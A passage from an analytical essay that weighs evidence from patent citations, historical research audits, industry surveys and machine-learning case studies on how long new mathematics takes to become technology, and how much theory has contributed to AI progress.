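The choice of period matters just as much in other studies. Science|Business' *Basic research takes an average of 3.7 years to be cited* (2023) covers 6,671 projects that the European Research Council funded between 2007 and 2016. Patent applications had cited work from 40% of them, after an average of 3.7 years. Even the earliest projects had only about 15 years to be cited, so any result that takes 30 years to be cited counted as unused.

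Starting from patents and looking back at the papers they cite avoids guessing about the future. *Breaking Out of the Ivory Tower* (2023) did this for research on how people interact with computers, and found that the cited papers were 10.5 years old on average, with a standard deviation of 6.8 years. The average age was also rising. This could happen even if inventors were not getting slower, because the field's main conferences began in the 1980s or later and every year there were more old papers to cite.

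The figure for mathematics also leaves out some useful theorems, because Web of Science, the database that Ahmadpoor and Jones used, assigns papers to fields by journal. Gallager, Viterbi and Arıkan all published their codes or decoders in a journal of information theory, which the database files under engineering and computer science. Key papers on compressed sensing by Donoho and by Candès, Romberg and Tao appeared in the same journal. Compressed sensing had the shortest lag among the case histories, and Tao is one of the world's best-known pure mathematicians, yet these papers don't count as mathematics. Results that look useful tend to go to applied journals, so the papers left under "mathematics" are mostly ones that nobody expected to use. The figure of 4.97 may be a fair estimate for pure mathematics, but it is too pessimistic for theorems in general.

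Mathematics also ranked last in a more recent study, *Linking Science and Industry* (Dorta-González, Rodríguez-Caro and Dorta-González, 2025), which compared 117,590 papers from 2014 to 2023 in six fields. The average paper had 1.89 patent citations. With other differences held constant, mathematics papers had about 1.1 fewer than papers in genetics, the field with the most. The sample contains only papers that some patent had already cited, so the study can show that mathematics papers get fewer patent citations once they have one, but not how likely they are to get the first.

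Dorta-González and colleagues also note that delays tend to be short in young technologies, and mention an estimate of three to four years for nanotechnology. AI is also young, so that estimate may be a better guide to its last step than the average of 6.66 years.

### Whether a citation means use

Patents can cite papers that the inventor never needed. Lawyers and patent examiners add citations, and the purpose of a citation is to mark out what the patent covers, not to credit influences. Arts and Melluso, in *Reliance on Scientific Ideas in Patenting*, collect surveys in which inventors said that roughly 50 to 70% of the papers their patents cited had not been important to the invention. Similarly, in a survey of 9,000 academics, more than half of the works they cited in their papers had only a minor influence on them.

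These doubts grow with each link in a chain. Suppose that 40% of citations from patents to papers reflect real influence, as do half of those between papers, and that the links are independent. Every link then reflects real influence in 20% of chains with D = 2, but in only 2.5% of chains with D = 5, which is typical of mathematics. Most connected papers have more than one chain, so the chance that a theorem contributed is higher. Still, calling a theorem "connected" to a patent is a much weaker claim than saying that someone used it.

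Citations to papers do carry some information about a patent, though. Ahmadpoor and Jones found that patents that cite papers directly were 52% more likely than others to become highly cited. Researchers also estimate a patent's value from stock prices, since a company's shares may rise when it gets a valuable patent. In *Revisiting the Private Value of Scientific Inventions* (2024), Arora, Belenzon and colleagues showed that the standard version of this method obscures differences between groups of patents. After correcting it, they found that patents based on science were worth more on average. These links may only reflect better-funded laboratories, however.

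Patent citations also miss a lot of use. *Patent Eligibility as a Function of New Use, Aggregation, and Preemption* (Pierce, 2017) explains that nobody can patent an abstract idea under US law. A theorem can therefore enter the patent record only as part of a more concrete invention. Inventors seldom claim the theorem itself, so they have little legal reason to cite the paper that proved it. Patent law thus accounts for some of the distance between mathematics and patents.

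Inventors often don't cite papers they know. Arts and Melluso looked at patents that used an idea from a paper by one of the patent's own inventors, and found that only 36% cited the paper. Researchers who count only the citations on a patent's front page can also miss papers cited elsewhere in it. Dorta-González and colleagues describe a study in which only 31% of the articles cited in the body of a patent also appeared in the front-page list.

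### Old ideas that nobody cites

Textbook mathematics is the largest omission. An engineer who uses a Fourier series doesn't cite Fourier, and often doesn't cite anyone.

Arts and Melluso tried to trace ideas from papers to patents by searching for phrases instead of citations. They took 27 million noun phrases from papers published since 1901, such as "monoclonal antibody", and found the first paper to use each one. Then they searched the full text of 7.7 million US patents granted between 1976 and mid-2023. Of these patents, 78% cited no paper, yet 95% of that group contained at least one phrase that had first appeared in a paper.

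On average, the papers that patents cited were 10 years old, while the scientific phrases in the patents were 46 years old. Patents almost never cite the source of an idea when that source is more than 25 years old, so citations rarely capture lags as long as those in most of the famous stories.

But the 46 years is an average over all the patents that contain a phrase, not the time until the first one does. If a phrase first appears in a paper in 1970 and in a patent in 1975, a 2020 patent that contains it still adds an age of 50 years to the average, although the first inventor used it after only five. An idea that engineers adopt at once and never give up will therefore raise the average every year. This measure repeatedly counts old ideas that inventors took for granted, which the age of cited papers leaves out.

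The phrases also give a rough idea of how much science gets used. About 19% of those that first appeared in a paper had appeared in a patent by 2023. Ideas also move from patents to papers, since 43% of the phrases found in both appeared in a patent first. This fits the suggestion that people often build something before anyone explains it, though we can't tell from a phrase whether a proof came later.

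Citations between patents and papers are a weaker guide to the use of mathematics than to the use of drug research, because a program can rely on a theorem without naming it, while a drug patent can hardly avoid naming the drug.

### Papers that wake up late

Researchers who study citations call a paper a "sleeping beauty" if it attracts almost no attention for many years and then suddenly becomes widely cited. Gallager's 1962 paper is a good example from coding theory.

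According to *Sleeping Beauties Cited in Patents* (2016), patents cited 16% of the sleeping beauties in physics, compared with about 4% of all papers. The first patent citation came after 13.7 years on average, with a range of 1 to 29 years. The longest gap was for a 1984 paper on the elasticity of polymer composites, which no patent cited until 2013.

A neglected paper counts as a sleeping beauty only if it later becomes widely cited, which also makes a patent more likely to cite it. The category excludes neglected papers that nobody ever rediscovered, so it would be a mistake to conclude that neglected papers in general are four times as promising as ordinary ones.

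The average time before a patent cited a sleeping beauty was about five years shorter for papers from the early 1990s than for those from the early 1980s. Inventors may have become faster at finding old work, but the later papers also had fewer years in which to be cited, which could account for the whole difference.

Patents may cite a neglected paper before academics take an interest in it. *Paper-Patent Citation Linkages as Early Signs for Predicting Delayed Recognized Knowledge* (2019) examined 99 patent-cited papers that academics recognised late, and compared the year of the first patent citation with the year academic interest took off. A patent citation could help predict which forgotten papers will matter. An AI system that searches old literature for useful results could use the same clue, but it would find few theorems that way because patents cite so few.

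### Who uses a new idea first

The case histories suggested that a theorem gets used quickly when its author is close to somebody with a problem. The patent data support this on a much larger scale. Arts and Melluso measured how many collaborations separated each inventor from the author whose idea they used. In the first five years after a paper appeared, 12% of the patents that used its idea came from inventors within two steps of an author, such as someone who had worked with the author's collaborator. Over the whole period, the share was under 1%.

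An idea usually has to pass from one kind of organisation to another to get from science to industry. Kellogg Insight reports that nearly 80% of the papers that patents cite directly come from universities and nonprofit institutions, while most of the patents that cite them belong to companies. At OpenAI and Anthropic, the people who run the AI provers work for the same company as the people who train the models, so a useful theorem would not have to move between organisations. Such closeness goes with early use, and if it also causes early use, averages from the whole economy will overstate the delay inside such a company.

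Patent data would be a poor way to find out how quickly AI companies use new mathematics. They can keep a training method secret or put it into software without patenting it. If they do apply for a patent, the US application normally becomes public only 18 months after filing. A company could use a theorem from December 2026 in January 2027 and file that month, and the application would normally not appear until the middle of 2028.

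## Audits, surveys and growth studies

Patents are only one way to link technology to research. In the 1960s, two American government agencies paid for studies that traced finished technologies back to the research behind them. The Department of Defense found that almost nothing new in its weapons came from undirected science, meaning research that aims to extend knowledge rather than to solve an assigned problem. The National Science Foundation, which funds such research, received a report that credited undirected science with most of the key events behind the technologies studied.

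### Two audits with opposite answers

The final report of the Pentagon's audit, the Office of the Director of Defense Research and Engineering's *Project HINDSIGHT* (1969), covers 20 military systems, including the Polaris and Minuteman missiles, a navigation satellite and two sea mines. Teams of scientists and engineers looked for anything in each system that its predecessor had lacked. They asked the designers where it came from, then interviewed the people the designers named, and so on back to the originator. Each new idea, together with the work that first tested it, counted as one Event. The teams documented 710 Events, perhaps a third to a half of those they could have found with more time. About 91% were technology and 9% were science. Undirected science accounted for 0.3%, or about two Events.

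*Technology in Retrospect and Critical Events in Science (TRACES)* (1968) charts about 340 key events in the history of five innovations: magnetic ferrites (used in early computer memories), the video tape recorder, the contraceptive pill, the electron microscope, and matrix isolation (a laboratory method for trapping unstable molecules). Roughly 70% of the events were undirected research, 20% were research with a practical mission, and 10% were development. The undirected research was most frequent 20 to 30 years before the innovation.

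Hindsight counted only work done after the Second World War, so it covered only 15 years for a missile designed in 1960, while TRACES went back as far as the 1850s. In TRACES, 70% of the undirected events had happened 20 years before the innovation, and 85% had happened ten years before. For mission-oriented research the figures were 38% and 62%. Using the midpoints between the 20-year and ten-year figures, a 15-year window would have missed about 78% of the undirected events but only half of the mission-oriented ones. If all the development work fell inside the window, undirected research would have made up about 44% of the remaining events, compared with 70% of all events in TRACES.

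So the window explains much of the disagreement, but 44% is still far above 0.3%. Hindsight compared each weapon with a predecessor, which must explain some of the rest. Calculus and Newton's mechanics help to steer both the old missile and the new one, so the comparison would have excluded them even without a cut-off date. The weapons were also mostly better versions of things the armed forces already had, whereas the pill and the video recorder were new kinds of product. Since every Event counted once, the transistor carried no more weight than a small improvement to a torpedo.

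The Office of the Director of Defense Research and Engineering warned that the project had not examined the role of basic science. Its report gives Newton's laws and Maxwell's equations as examples of undirected research that becomes useful because engineers learn it as students. The 0.3% is best read as the share of the difference between one weapon and its successor that came from recent undirected science.

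Some mathematics did contribute to the systems. Information theory and filter theory, which deals with extracting a signal from noise, belong to one of four bodies of research that many of the systems relied on. Most of this research was independent of any particular weapon, but the people who guided it knew in detail the problems design engineers faced. That fits the histories of Viterbi's algorithm and compressed sensing, where the mathematics was done close to people who had a use for it.

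Much of the knowledge did not exist when the projects began. For the Lance missile, 41% of Events came after development had started, and for Minuteman II it was 60%. In at least three projects, development went ahead after experts wrongly said that all the necessary science and technology was in hand. When engineers then ran into a problem, somebody had to do new research to solve it. An AI company with its own prover could likewise request theorems as problems came up.

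Chait, Lyons and colleagues revisited Hindsight in *Enhancing Army Science and Technology* (2007), using four Army systems, including the Abrams tank and the Apache helicopter. They followed each system from conceptual design to full-scale production. Starting at conceptual design again favours recent engineering over old science.

### Asking the companies

For *Academic research and industrial innovation* (1991), the economist Edwin Mansfield surveyed research executives at 76 large American firms in seven industries about the products and processes the firms had introduced between 1975 and 1985. The executives said that 11% of the products and 9% of the processes would have come at least a year later without recent academic research. Another 8% of products and 6% of processes had received "very substantial aid" from it.

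The shares ranged from 27% of new products in drugs to 1% in oil. In information processing, the industry closest to AI, the share was 11%, with another 17% of new products substantially aided.

On average, the products and processes that depended on academic research reached the market seven years after it. But Mansfield defined "recent" as within 15 years of the product's introduction, so no lag in the survey could be longer than that. The effect of such a cap is easy to underestimate. Suppose that research has the same chance of finding its first use in every year after publication, and that the true average wait is μ years. The uses that arrive within T years then have an average wait of

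μ − T / (e^(T/μ) − 1).

Under this assumption, a survey with Mansfield's 15-year cap (T = 15) would measure an average of 5.7 years if the true average were 10, 6.6 if it were 20, and 7.1 if it were 50. The measured average would therefore be about six or seven years almost regardless of the true one.

Mansfield was somewhat reassured by an earlier study by Gellman, which had no such cap and found an average lag of 7.2 years for innovations from 1953 to 1973. However, Gellman counted inventions conceived at universities. An inventor has already seen a use for the research, so the matching stage is over before the measured lag begins.

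Mansfield also measured lags from a late starting point. If a product needed several academic findings, he counted from the most recent one. A 1983 product that needed a theorem from 1970 and an experiment from 1979 would have a lag of four years.

The executives also estimated how much longer the products that depended on academic research would have taken without it, and the average was at least nine years. This is relevant to whether someone would have reinvented an old theorem anyway. Mansfield thought the delay would be so long largely because companies had little incentive to do the research themselves. It often looked useless to them, and when it didn't, they often couldn't keep the benefits. A cheap AI prover would weaken the first reason, since a company can afford to ask many unpromising questions if each answer costs a few dollars. The nine-year figure is also a guess about a world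 without university research, and Mansfield warned that such estimates could be far off.

A follow-up, *Academic research and industrial innovation* (Mansfield, 1998), covered 77 firms from 1986 to 1994. AcaWiki's summary reports that the share of innovations that depended on academic research stayed above 10% and that the lag became significantly shorter. The same 15-year cap applied.

### Papers and economic growth

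Economists can also look for the effects of research without asking anyone where an idea came from. In 1990 James Adams compared productivity growth in American manufacturing industries with the number of scientific papers published earlier, and estimated a lag of about two decades between publication and growth. *Academic Science, Industrial R&D, and the Growth of Inputs* (Adams and Sveikauskas, 1993) used the same counts of papers to explain how fast industries added workers, equipment and other inputs.

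They first counted the papers published worldwide in each field, in most cases from early in the twentieth century to 1983, and added them up into a stock, with older papers losing value over time. Then they estimated how much of each field an industry could absorb from the number of scientists it employed in that field. An industry's stock of knowledge is

K = R₁N₁ + R₂N₂ + … ,

where R₁ is the number of scientists the industry employs in field 1 and N₁ is the stock of papers in that field some years earlier. To find the lag, Adams and Sveikauskas tried different numbers of years and kept those with the strongest statistical effects. The best lags were 5 to 10 years for computer science and engineering, and 20 to 30 years for basic sciences such as chemistry and physics. They gave no separate lag for mathematics. If it behaves like physics, 20 to 30 years would be a fair guess, but nothing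 in their results tests that.

The weights understate the contribution of mathematics. In an industry with 10 mathematicians and 990 engineers, and equal stocks of papers in the two fields, doubling the stock of mathematics papers would raise K by only 1%, even if the engineers used mathematics all day.

It is also hard to identify a lag when the number of papers grows smoothly. If the stock of papers grew by exactly 5% a year, the stock ten years ago would always be 61% of today's, and the stock 20 years ago would always be 38%. Either lagged series would then explain industrial growth equally well. Researchers can distinguish a ten-year lag from a 20-year one only when growth is irregular, for example because of wars or sudden increases in funding. In their review of this literature, *The economic benefits of publicly funded basic research*, Salter and Martin (2001) also caution that econometric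 studies have methodological limitations. Computer science had been a university subject for little more than 20 years when the data ended, so the data could not show a 30-year lag in that field.

These lags end only when an industry's figures change, which takes much wider adoption than a first use. Adams, Clemmons and Stephan (2006) measured the time to an earlier event, when scientists at one organisation cite a paper from another. Between universities and companies, the most common delay was about three years. If companies hear of most research that soon, most of a 20-year lag must be spent working out how to use the research, building something and selling it. However, the most common delay can be much shorter than the average.

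### Britain's impact case studies

British universities have to document the practical effects of their research because their public funding depends partly on those effects. The Research Excellence Framework, a national assessment held in 2014 and 2021, asked departments for five-page case studies. The 2021 exercise produced more than 6,000, according to UKRI (2023), the country's main public research funder. Mathematics departments also submitted case studies, so the collection is one record of how mathematical research gets used.

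The UK's 2021 Research Excellence Framework is a poor source for measuring lags. The research had to date from 2000 or later and the impact from between August 2013 and December 2020, so the longest possible lag was 21 years. A department could not submit a theorem from 1985 that transformed an industry in 2018.

The rules also affect the dates on the forms. The University of Southampton's *Improving mathematics education through classroom resources and teacher professional development* gives June 2009 to July 2019 for the research and August 2013 to July 2020 for the impact. The four years between the start dates may overstate the lag, because August 2013 was the first month in which impact counted and the impact may have begun earlier.

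Impact in REF 2021 covers far more than technology. The University of Bath's case study *Changing perspectives on the relevance of mathematics research to the modern world* describes how Chris Budd, an applied mathematician, uses his own research to explain mathematics to the public. That work is beneficial, but it has no bearing on how soon a theorem ends up in a device. Departments also chose which cases to submit, so we can't tell from the collection what share of mathematics gets used.

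### Where the designs agree

| Study | Oldest research it could count | Delay |
|---|---|---|
| Hindsight | 1945 | About 9 years for directed basic research, 20 or more for some undirected |
| TRACES | No fixed limit | Undirected research peaked 20–30 years before the innovation |
| Mansfield | 15 years before the product | 7 years on average |
| Adams and Sveikauskas | Early twentieth century | 5–10 years for computer science and engineering, 20–30 for basic science |
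| UK case studies, 2021 | 2000 | No average; 21 years at most |

Hindsight and TRACES disagree about how much undirected science matters, but both estimate that it takes two decades or more to become technology, as do Adams and Sveikauskas. Patent citations implied 17 to 20 years for mathematics. Research closer to a known problem took roughly five to ten years. Mansfield's seven-year figure is weak evidence for that shorter range, because the cap in his study would have produced a similar number anyway.

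Even five years is too long for a fast takeoff, but these figures include years spent building factories and replacing equipment, which AI developers can mostly skip.

The designs differ in whether they could detect a theorem that somebody used indirectly. Suppose an engineer's 1978 paper builds on a theorem from 1960, and a company turns the paper into a product in 1983. Mansfield's executives would have named the paper, and the theorem would have been too old to count. Hindsight's investigators might have reached the theorem by asking one source after another, provided the previous product hadn't used it. TRACES had the best chance of finding it because its researchers followed the chain without a cut-off date, but they covered only five innovations, none of them mainly mathematical. Adams's method doesn't need anybody to remember the theorem, but it would still credit the engineering paper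 unless the industry employed mathematicians.

Like patent citations, all of these designs miss the mathematics that engineers learned as students. A Congressional Budget Office memorandum lists the omission of training benefits among the weaknesses of Mansfield's estimate of the economic return to academic research. A new theorem normally takes years to enter textbooks and more years to reach working engineers. An AI research system can read the paper on the day it appears, so it could skip that wait and go straight to matching.

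## How much of AI's progress came from new mathematics

The audits of the 1960s relied on interviews about where a missile's components had come from. Machine learning is better documented, because researchers usually post their papers as soon as they finish them, cite the mathematics they use and often release their code. Other people can then date each step from a theorem to a product, and can sometimes rerun an experiment without the new technique to see how much it contributed.

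Five pieces of mathematics that ended up in large AI models show how fast mathematics can become technology. We can't tell from them how often this happens, because all five are successes. Studies that divide AI's gains among their causes are better evidence for that.

### Running a diffusion backwards

If you keep adding random noise to a photograph, you end up with static. Many image generators do the reverse, starting from static and removing noise until a picture appears. Anderson (1982), in *Reverse-time diffusion equation models*, worked out what one needs to know to run such a process backwards. Suppose noise enters according to

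dx = f(x, t) dt + g(t) dw,

where f is a steady push, g is the strength of the noise and dw is a tiny random kick. The reverse process is then

dx = [f(x, t) − g(t)² s(x, t)] dt + g(t) dw,

with time running backwards. The only new ingredient is s, the score, which points in the direction in which the data become more probable fastest. If the noisy data form a bell curve with mean 0 and variance v, for example, the score at x is −x/v, so the reverse process pulls every point towards the middle, and pulls distant points harder. Nobody can write down the score for photographs, but a neural network can learn it by guessing what noise someone has added to a picture. *A Unified Measure-Theoretic View of Diffusion, Score-Based, and Flow Matching Generative Models* (2026) identifies Anderson's result as the reason that learning the score is enough.

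*Score-Based Generative Modeling through Stochastic Differential Equations* (Song, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues, 2020) applied Anderson's reverse-time diffusion equation, then 38 years old, to image generation. DALL-E 2 and Stable Diffusion, which made diffusion models famous, followed within two years. According to the Australian Academy of Science's archive entry, *Drafts and reprint of paper "Reverse-time diffusion equation models" by Anderson*, the paper went unremarked for about 40 years. Anderson had meant the equation to help clean up noisy signals, so it was applied mathematics from the start.

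Diffusion models already existed when the forgotten theorem was applied to them, so the theorem did not make image generators possible. *Deep Unsupervised Learning using Nonequilibrium Thermodynamics* (Sohl-Dickstein, Weiss and colleagues, 2015) had introduced one five years earlier, using ideas from physics. The method depends on the reverse of each noising step having the same mathematical form as the step itself if the step is small enough, and for this the paper cites a 1949 work by the probabilist William Feller. By mid-2020 other researchers had made the method produce convincing pictures.

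Using Anderson's equation, researchers showed that two successful families of models were versions of one process, and they could generate images with standard equation solvers. Song and colleagues then produced the first 1,024 × 1,024 images from a model of this kind, but they had also improved the network's architecture.

Jascha Sohl-Dickstein co-wrote both papers. An AI system good at matching problems to old theorems might have made the connection in 2015. It would have saved less than the full five years, because researchers spent much of that time improving the networks.

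### Straight paths from noise to pictures

Optimal transport is the study of the most efficient way to turn one distribution of material into another. Gaspard Monge posed the problem in 1781 for moving soil. In 1997 Robert McCann, who was studying models of gases, described the intermediate distributions that arise when every particle travels in a straight line at constant speed. *Flow Matching for Generative Modeling* (Lipman, Chen and colleagues, 2022) used his construction to train image generators.

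If x₀ is a picture and ε is random static, a point on the straight line between them is (1 − t)x₀ + tε, and its velocity is ε − x₀. During training, the network takes the point as input and predicts its velocity. Lines to many different pictures pass through the same point, but the network can output only one velocity there. If training penalises the squared error, the best output is the average velocity.

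Lipman and colleagues proved that moving every point at the average velocity turns the cloud of static into the distribution of pictures. They also proved that training on one picture at a time improves the network in the same way, on average, as training on the average velocity, which is impractical to compute.

These were new theorems, but the proofs fit in an appendix. *Meta Flow Matching* (2024) credits three independent groups with proposing the approach in 2022, and an AI prover would have saved those groups little time. Optimal transport also contributes less than one might expect. Lipman and colleagues note that the combined flow need not be optimal, even though the path to each individual picture is.

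Stability AI adopted straight paths for Stable Diffusion 3 about 17 months later. Before training the final model, Esser, Kulal and colleagues (2024) compared 61 versions of the training objective under 24 combinations of datasets and settings in *Scaling Rectified Flow Transformers for High-Resolution Image Synthesis*. The plain straight-line method had an average rank of 5.67, compared with 2.88 for an older diffusion objective (lower is better). Training the network more on the middle of the path, where the velocity is hardest to predict, improved the method's average rank to 1.54, the best of all. The method that came from mathematics was good, but the researchers needed experiments to make it the best. Flux, another well-known image generator, also uses this approach, according to *ConceptAttention* (2025).

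### Three cases from language models

Developers of large models have to choose a learning rate, which controls how far each training step moves the model's weights. Trying many rates on the full model would cost too much, and the best rate for a small model is usually wrong for a large one. The theory of very wide networks offers a way around this problem. It began in 1994, when Radford Neal showed that a simple network with random weights becomes easier to analyze mathematically as its width goes to infinity. In 2020, Greg Yang and Edward Hu worked out how to scale a network so that it still learns useful features in that limit.

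A rough version of their rule takes a few lines to derive. With Adam, the most popular optimizer, each weight moves by about the learning rate η at every step, so the sum computed by a neuron with n inputs can shift by about nη. If the network doubles in width, η must halve to keep the shift the same. A rate that works at a width of 256 should therefore be 16 times smaller at 4,096. In 2022 Yang and collaborators at Microsoft and OpenAI tuned a model with 40 million parameters and transferred the settings to one with 6.7 billion. The tuning used about 7% as much compute as training the large model once.

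Yang's general results needed new theorems, though a patient engineer could have found the learning-rate rule by plotting the best learning rate against network width. The neural tangent kernel theorem of 2018, a more famous result about wide networks, has been less useful to developers because it describes networks whose internal features barely change during training.

State-space models, a rival to the transformer, draw partly on much older mathematics. They process a text piece by piece and compress what came before into a fixed number of values. Aaron Voelker and colleagues in 2019, and Albert Gu, Tri Dao and colleagues in 2020, did this by approximation, storing the coefficients of a polynomial that fits the input so far and updating them as new input arrives. They used polynomials that Adrien-Marie Legendre had published in 1785 in work on gravity. Gu and colleagues later reported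 that replacing a random update rule with one derived this way raised accuracy from 60% to 98% on a test of recognising handwritten digits one pixel at a time.

Gu and Dao developed the idea into Mamba in 2023, and AI21 Labs used it in Jamba, a language model with 52 billion parameters, in March 2024. The mathematics of polynomials had helped researchers find a good design, but Mamba performed about equally well when Gu and Dao gave it random starting values instead of values derived from the theory.

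The Muon optimizer adapts a method that Günther Schulz published in 1933 for inverting matrices. By the early 1970s numerical analysts were using a relative of it to make the directions in a matrix equally strong. That is useful in training because a few directions tend to dominate each update to a network's weights. In the simplest version, one step changes a direction of strength s to

1.5s − 0.5s³.

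A direction that starts at 0.5 goes to 0.69, 0.87 and then 0.98, and keeps approaching 1. Keller Jordan and collaborators introduced Muon in October 2024 with different coefficients, which boost weak directions faster but never settle at 1. They accepted this because the networks trained just as well. In July 2025 the Chinese company Moonshot AI released Kimi K2, a trillion-parameter model trained with a version of Muon.

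### How long the five took

| Mathematics | Age when machine learning took it up | From machine-learning paper to large model | New theorem needed? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reverse-time diffusion (1982) | 38 years | Under 2 years (2020–2022) | No |
| McCann's straight-line paths (1997) | 25 years | 17 months (2022–2024) | Yes, with short proofs |
| Limits of wide networks (1994) | Began in machine learning | 16 months (2020–2022), from the version that developers use | Yes |
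| Legendre's polynomials (1785) | 234 years | About 4 years (2019–2024) | New formulas only |
| Schulz's iteration (1933) | 91 years | 9 months (2024–2025) | No |

The mathematics was often old, but it was used in a large model nine months to about four years after machine-learning researchers took it up. Most of these delays would fit into even a fast takeoff. Nobody needed to train a neural network in 1933, so the earlier delay, which lasted decades, was mostly due to a lack of demand, as with finite fields.

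None of the five is a clear case of pure mathematics. McCann's work comes closest, but he was studying gases. In each case, developers needed someone to notice a connection, work out a modest result and test it on a large enough model, but they didn't have to wait for anyone to solve a famous open problem.

### Advances that came from experiments

Google researchers introduced the transformer, the design behind nearly all large language models, in 2017. It relates every word in a passage directly to the others through attention, a mechanism that earlier translation systems had already used. Its inventors kept the design because it translated better and trained faster, which no theorem had predicted. Patel (2026), in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, remarks that deep learning in general has not needed much new theory.

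Scaling laws, which predict a model's performance from its size and the amount of training data, are also experimental. Researchers at DeepMind trained hundreds of models for a 2022 paper known as Chinchilla and fitted the formula

L = 406.4/N^0.34 + 410.7/D^0.28 + 1.69,

where L is the model's error in predicting text, N is its number of parameters and D is the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) in its training data. Ordinary calculus then gives the best split of a computing budget between N and D. For a budget of 1.3 × 10²² operations, the answer is about 6 billion parameters and 370 billion tokens. An earlier law from OpenAI, published by Jared Kaplan and colleagues in 2020, would have recommended about 50 billion parameters and only 43 billion tokens. Its exponents were off, partly because Kaplan and colleagues had fitted them to small models. Larger experiments corrected the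 mistake.

*The Role of Rigor in Artificial Intelligence* (2026) suggests why AI can advance without much theory. Developers can train a system directly on the measure they want to improve, test it and train it again, which medical researchers can't do with patients.

Developers don't worry much about missing proofs. The optimizer Adam came with a proof of convergence in 2014. Four years later, researchers at Google found an error in the proof and constructed a simple problem on which Adam fails, but Adam remained the standard choice.

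### Which changes made training more efficient

AI makes algorithmic progress when better methods reduce the computing power needed to reach a given level of performance. In 2024, Anson Ho and colleagues estimated from records of published language models that methods had become about 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. We can't tell from this total which inventions mattered, or whether there was a steady stream of them.

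In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) trained small transformers, changed one component at a time, and measured how much more computing each altered model needed to reach the same error. Most changes affected the computing needed by less than a factor of two. The improvements also overlapped, so their combined gain over LSTMs, the networks that came before the transformer, was a factor of 7.9 rather than the 21.7 predicted by multiplying the separate gains.

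They then trained both kinds of network at various sizes up to 29 million parameters. The part of the error that training can remove fell in proportion to computing power raised to the power −0.093 for transformers and −0.067 for LSTMs. At these rates, halving that part of the error takes about 1,700 times as much computing for a transformer and about 31,000 times as much for an LSTM. The transformer's advantage therefore grows as developers use more computing power, even if nobody invents anything new.

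Gundlach and colleagues extended these trends to a typical budget for a notable model in 2023 and estimated a 3,360-fold total gain. Because the gains multiply, the shares below are shares of the logarithm of that total.

| Change | Gain at 2023 budgets | Share |
|---|---|---|
| LSTM to transformer | 352× | 72% |
| Kaplan's scaling law to Chinchilla's | 3.7× | 16% |
| All other changes studied | 2.6× | 12% |

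The totals are much less certain than they look. Varying the gap between the two exponents by up to 25% either way, with the small-scale results held fixed, gives an overall gain of anywhere from 485 to 35,860 times. An earlier version by Gundlach and colleagues put the total at 6,930 times. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* objected to the paper's extrapolation across about five orders of magnitude.

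Estimates for individual changes also differ. Gundlach and colleagues estimated a twofold gain at every scale from mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their parameters for each token. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* cites later estimates of 7 to 20 times for large training runs. The higher estimates would change the shares a lot, but they wouldn't increase the share of theory, because developers found mixture-of-experts models by experiment too.

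Better data may matter more than most of these changes. Dwarkesh Podcast's *Pretraining progress is mostly data* describes an experiment that combined public model recipes and datasets from 2019 to 2025. Data improvements cut the computing needed by a factor of 12.0, and changes to the recipes cut it by 3.7. The models were small, and the recipes may have helped more by making very large training runs possible. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) reaches a similar figure by a different method. It guesses that improvements to the core learning method since 2018, excluding the transformer itself and the tuning of its settings, add up to less than a factor of ten.

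Newer estimates put the overall rate higher than Ho and colleagues did. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) found that efficiency improved about ninefold a year among the most efficient models, with a range of 3 to 40. If that estimate is right, Gundlach and colleagues' list leaves out much of what has happened since 2023.

### What share belongs to theory

None of these studies has a category for mathematics, so any estimate of its share involves judgment. The transformer and the correction to the scaling law came from experiments, so by Gundlach and colleagues' accounting, at most 12% of the gain could have come from mathematics. If mixture-of-experts models supply a factor of two of the remaining 2.6-fold gain, everything else contributes a factor of about 1.3, or 3% of the total.

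Even that 3% is only partly theory. One of the changes is an activation function (the rule for how strongly a neuron responds) whose inventor, Noam Shazeer, attributed its success only to "divine benevolence". The most mathematical change is rotary encoding, which uses centuries-old trigonometry to mark a word's position by rotating pairs of numbers, so that position affects the comparison of two words only through the distance between them.

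A more generous estimate would include Muon, which came too late for the study. Moonshot AI reported that Muon roughly halved the computing needed for training. Crediting mathematics with that entire saving and the whole 3% would raise its share to about 11%. A reasonable guess for mathematics' share of progress in language models is therefore a few per cent, with a plausible range from almost nothing to about a tenth.

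This covers only the efficiency of pretraining, the first and longest stage of training. Much of the progress of the last two years came from later stages, where theory may have contributed more. Direct preference optimization, for example, trains a model on people's choices between pairs of answers. Researchers at Stanford derived it with about a page of algebra in May 2023, and Meta used it for Llama 3 less than a year later. Mathematics also contributed more to image generators than to language models, although nobody has divided up the gains in image generation in the same way.

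Companies may be keeping useful theory secret. *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (2026) found that firms' private methods and methods shared across the industry contributed about equally to reducing the size of the smallest model that can reach a given score. Outsiders can't tell how many of the private methods began with a theorem.

The answer also depends on what counts as a contribution. Neural networks learn by repeated use of the chain rule, which dates from the seventeenth century, and none of the gains would have been possible without it. These studies, like the Pentagon's audit of weapons, compare each system with its predecessor, so they leave out the mathematics that both systems rely on.

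### Would cheap proofs change this?

Theory may have contributed little to AI's progress because there was so little of it. A useful theorem about neural networks could take a skilled person months, while a small training run took an afternoon, so developers sensibly relied on training runs. Similarly, builders in the 1850s used almost no aluminium because it was a precious metal. If a proof now costs a few dollars and takes less than a day, theory's past share of progress may be a poor guide to its future share.

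The effect of more theorems on AI progress depends on how quickly returns diminish. Suppose that theory supplies 3% of each year's progress, and that AI makes theorems ten times as plentiful. If theory's contribution grew in proportion to the number of theorems, overall progress would be 27% faster. If it grew only as the square root of that number, progress would be about 6% faster. With a hundred times as many theorems, progress would be nearly 300% faster in the first case and 27% faster in the second.

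Theory would be most valuable where experiments cost the most. Gundlach and colleagues warn that an improvement that helps a large model a lot can look modest in a small one, so developers may miss it or have to spend heavily to find it. A theorem that predicted large-scale behaviour from small runs could save much of that money. Yang's rule already does this for learning rates, and a similar result for scaling laws might have exposed Kaplan's mistake before companies trained large models on too little data.

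But researchers have already published a great many theorems about neural networks in the past decade, and developers have ignored most of them, often because the proofs assume infinitely wide networks or unrealistically simple data. If proofs took less work, it would be easier to try out other assumptions, but someone would still have to find ones that describe real models and lead to useful conclusions. The five cases also give little sign that good ideas are being held up by a lack of proofs.

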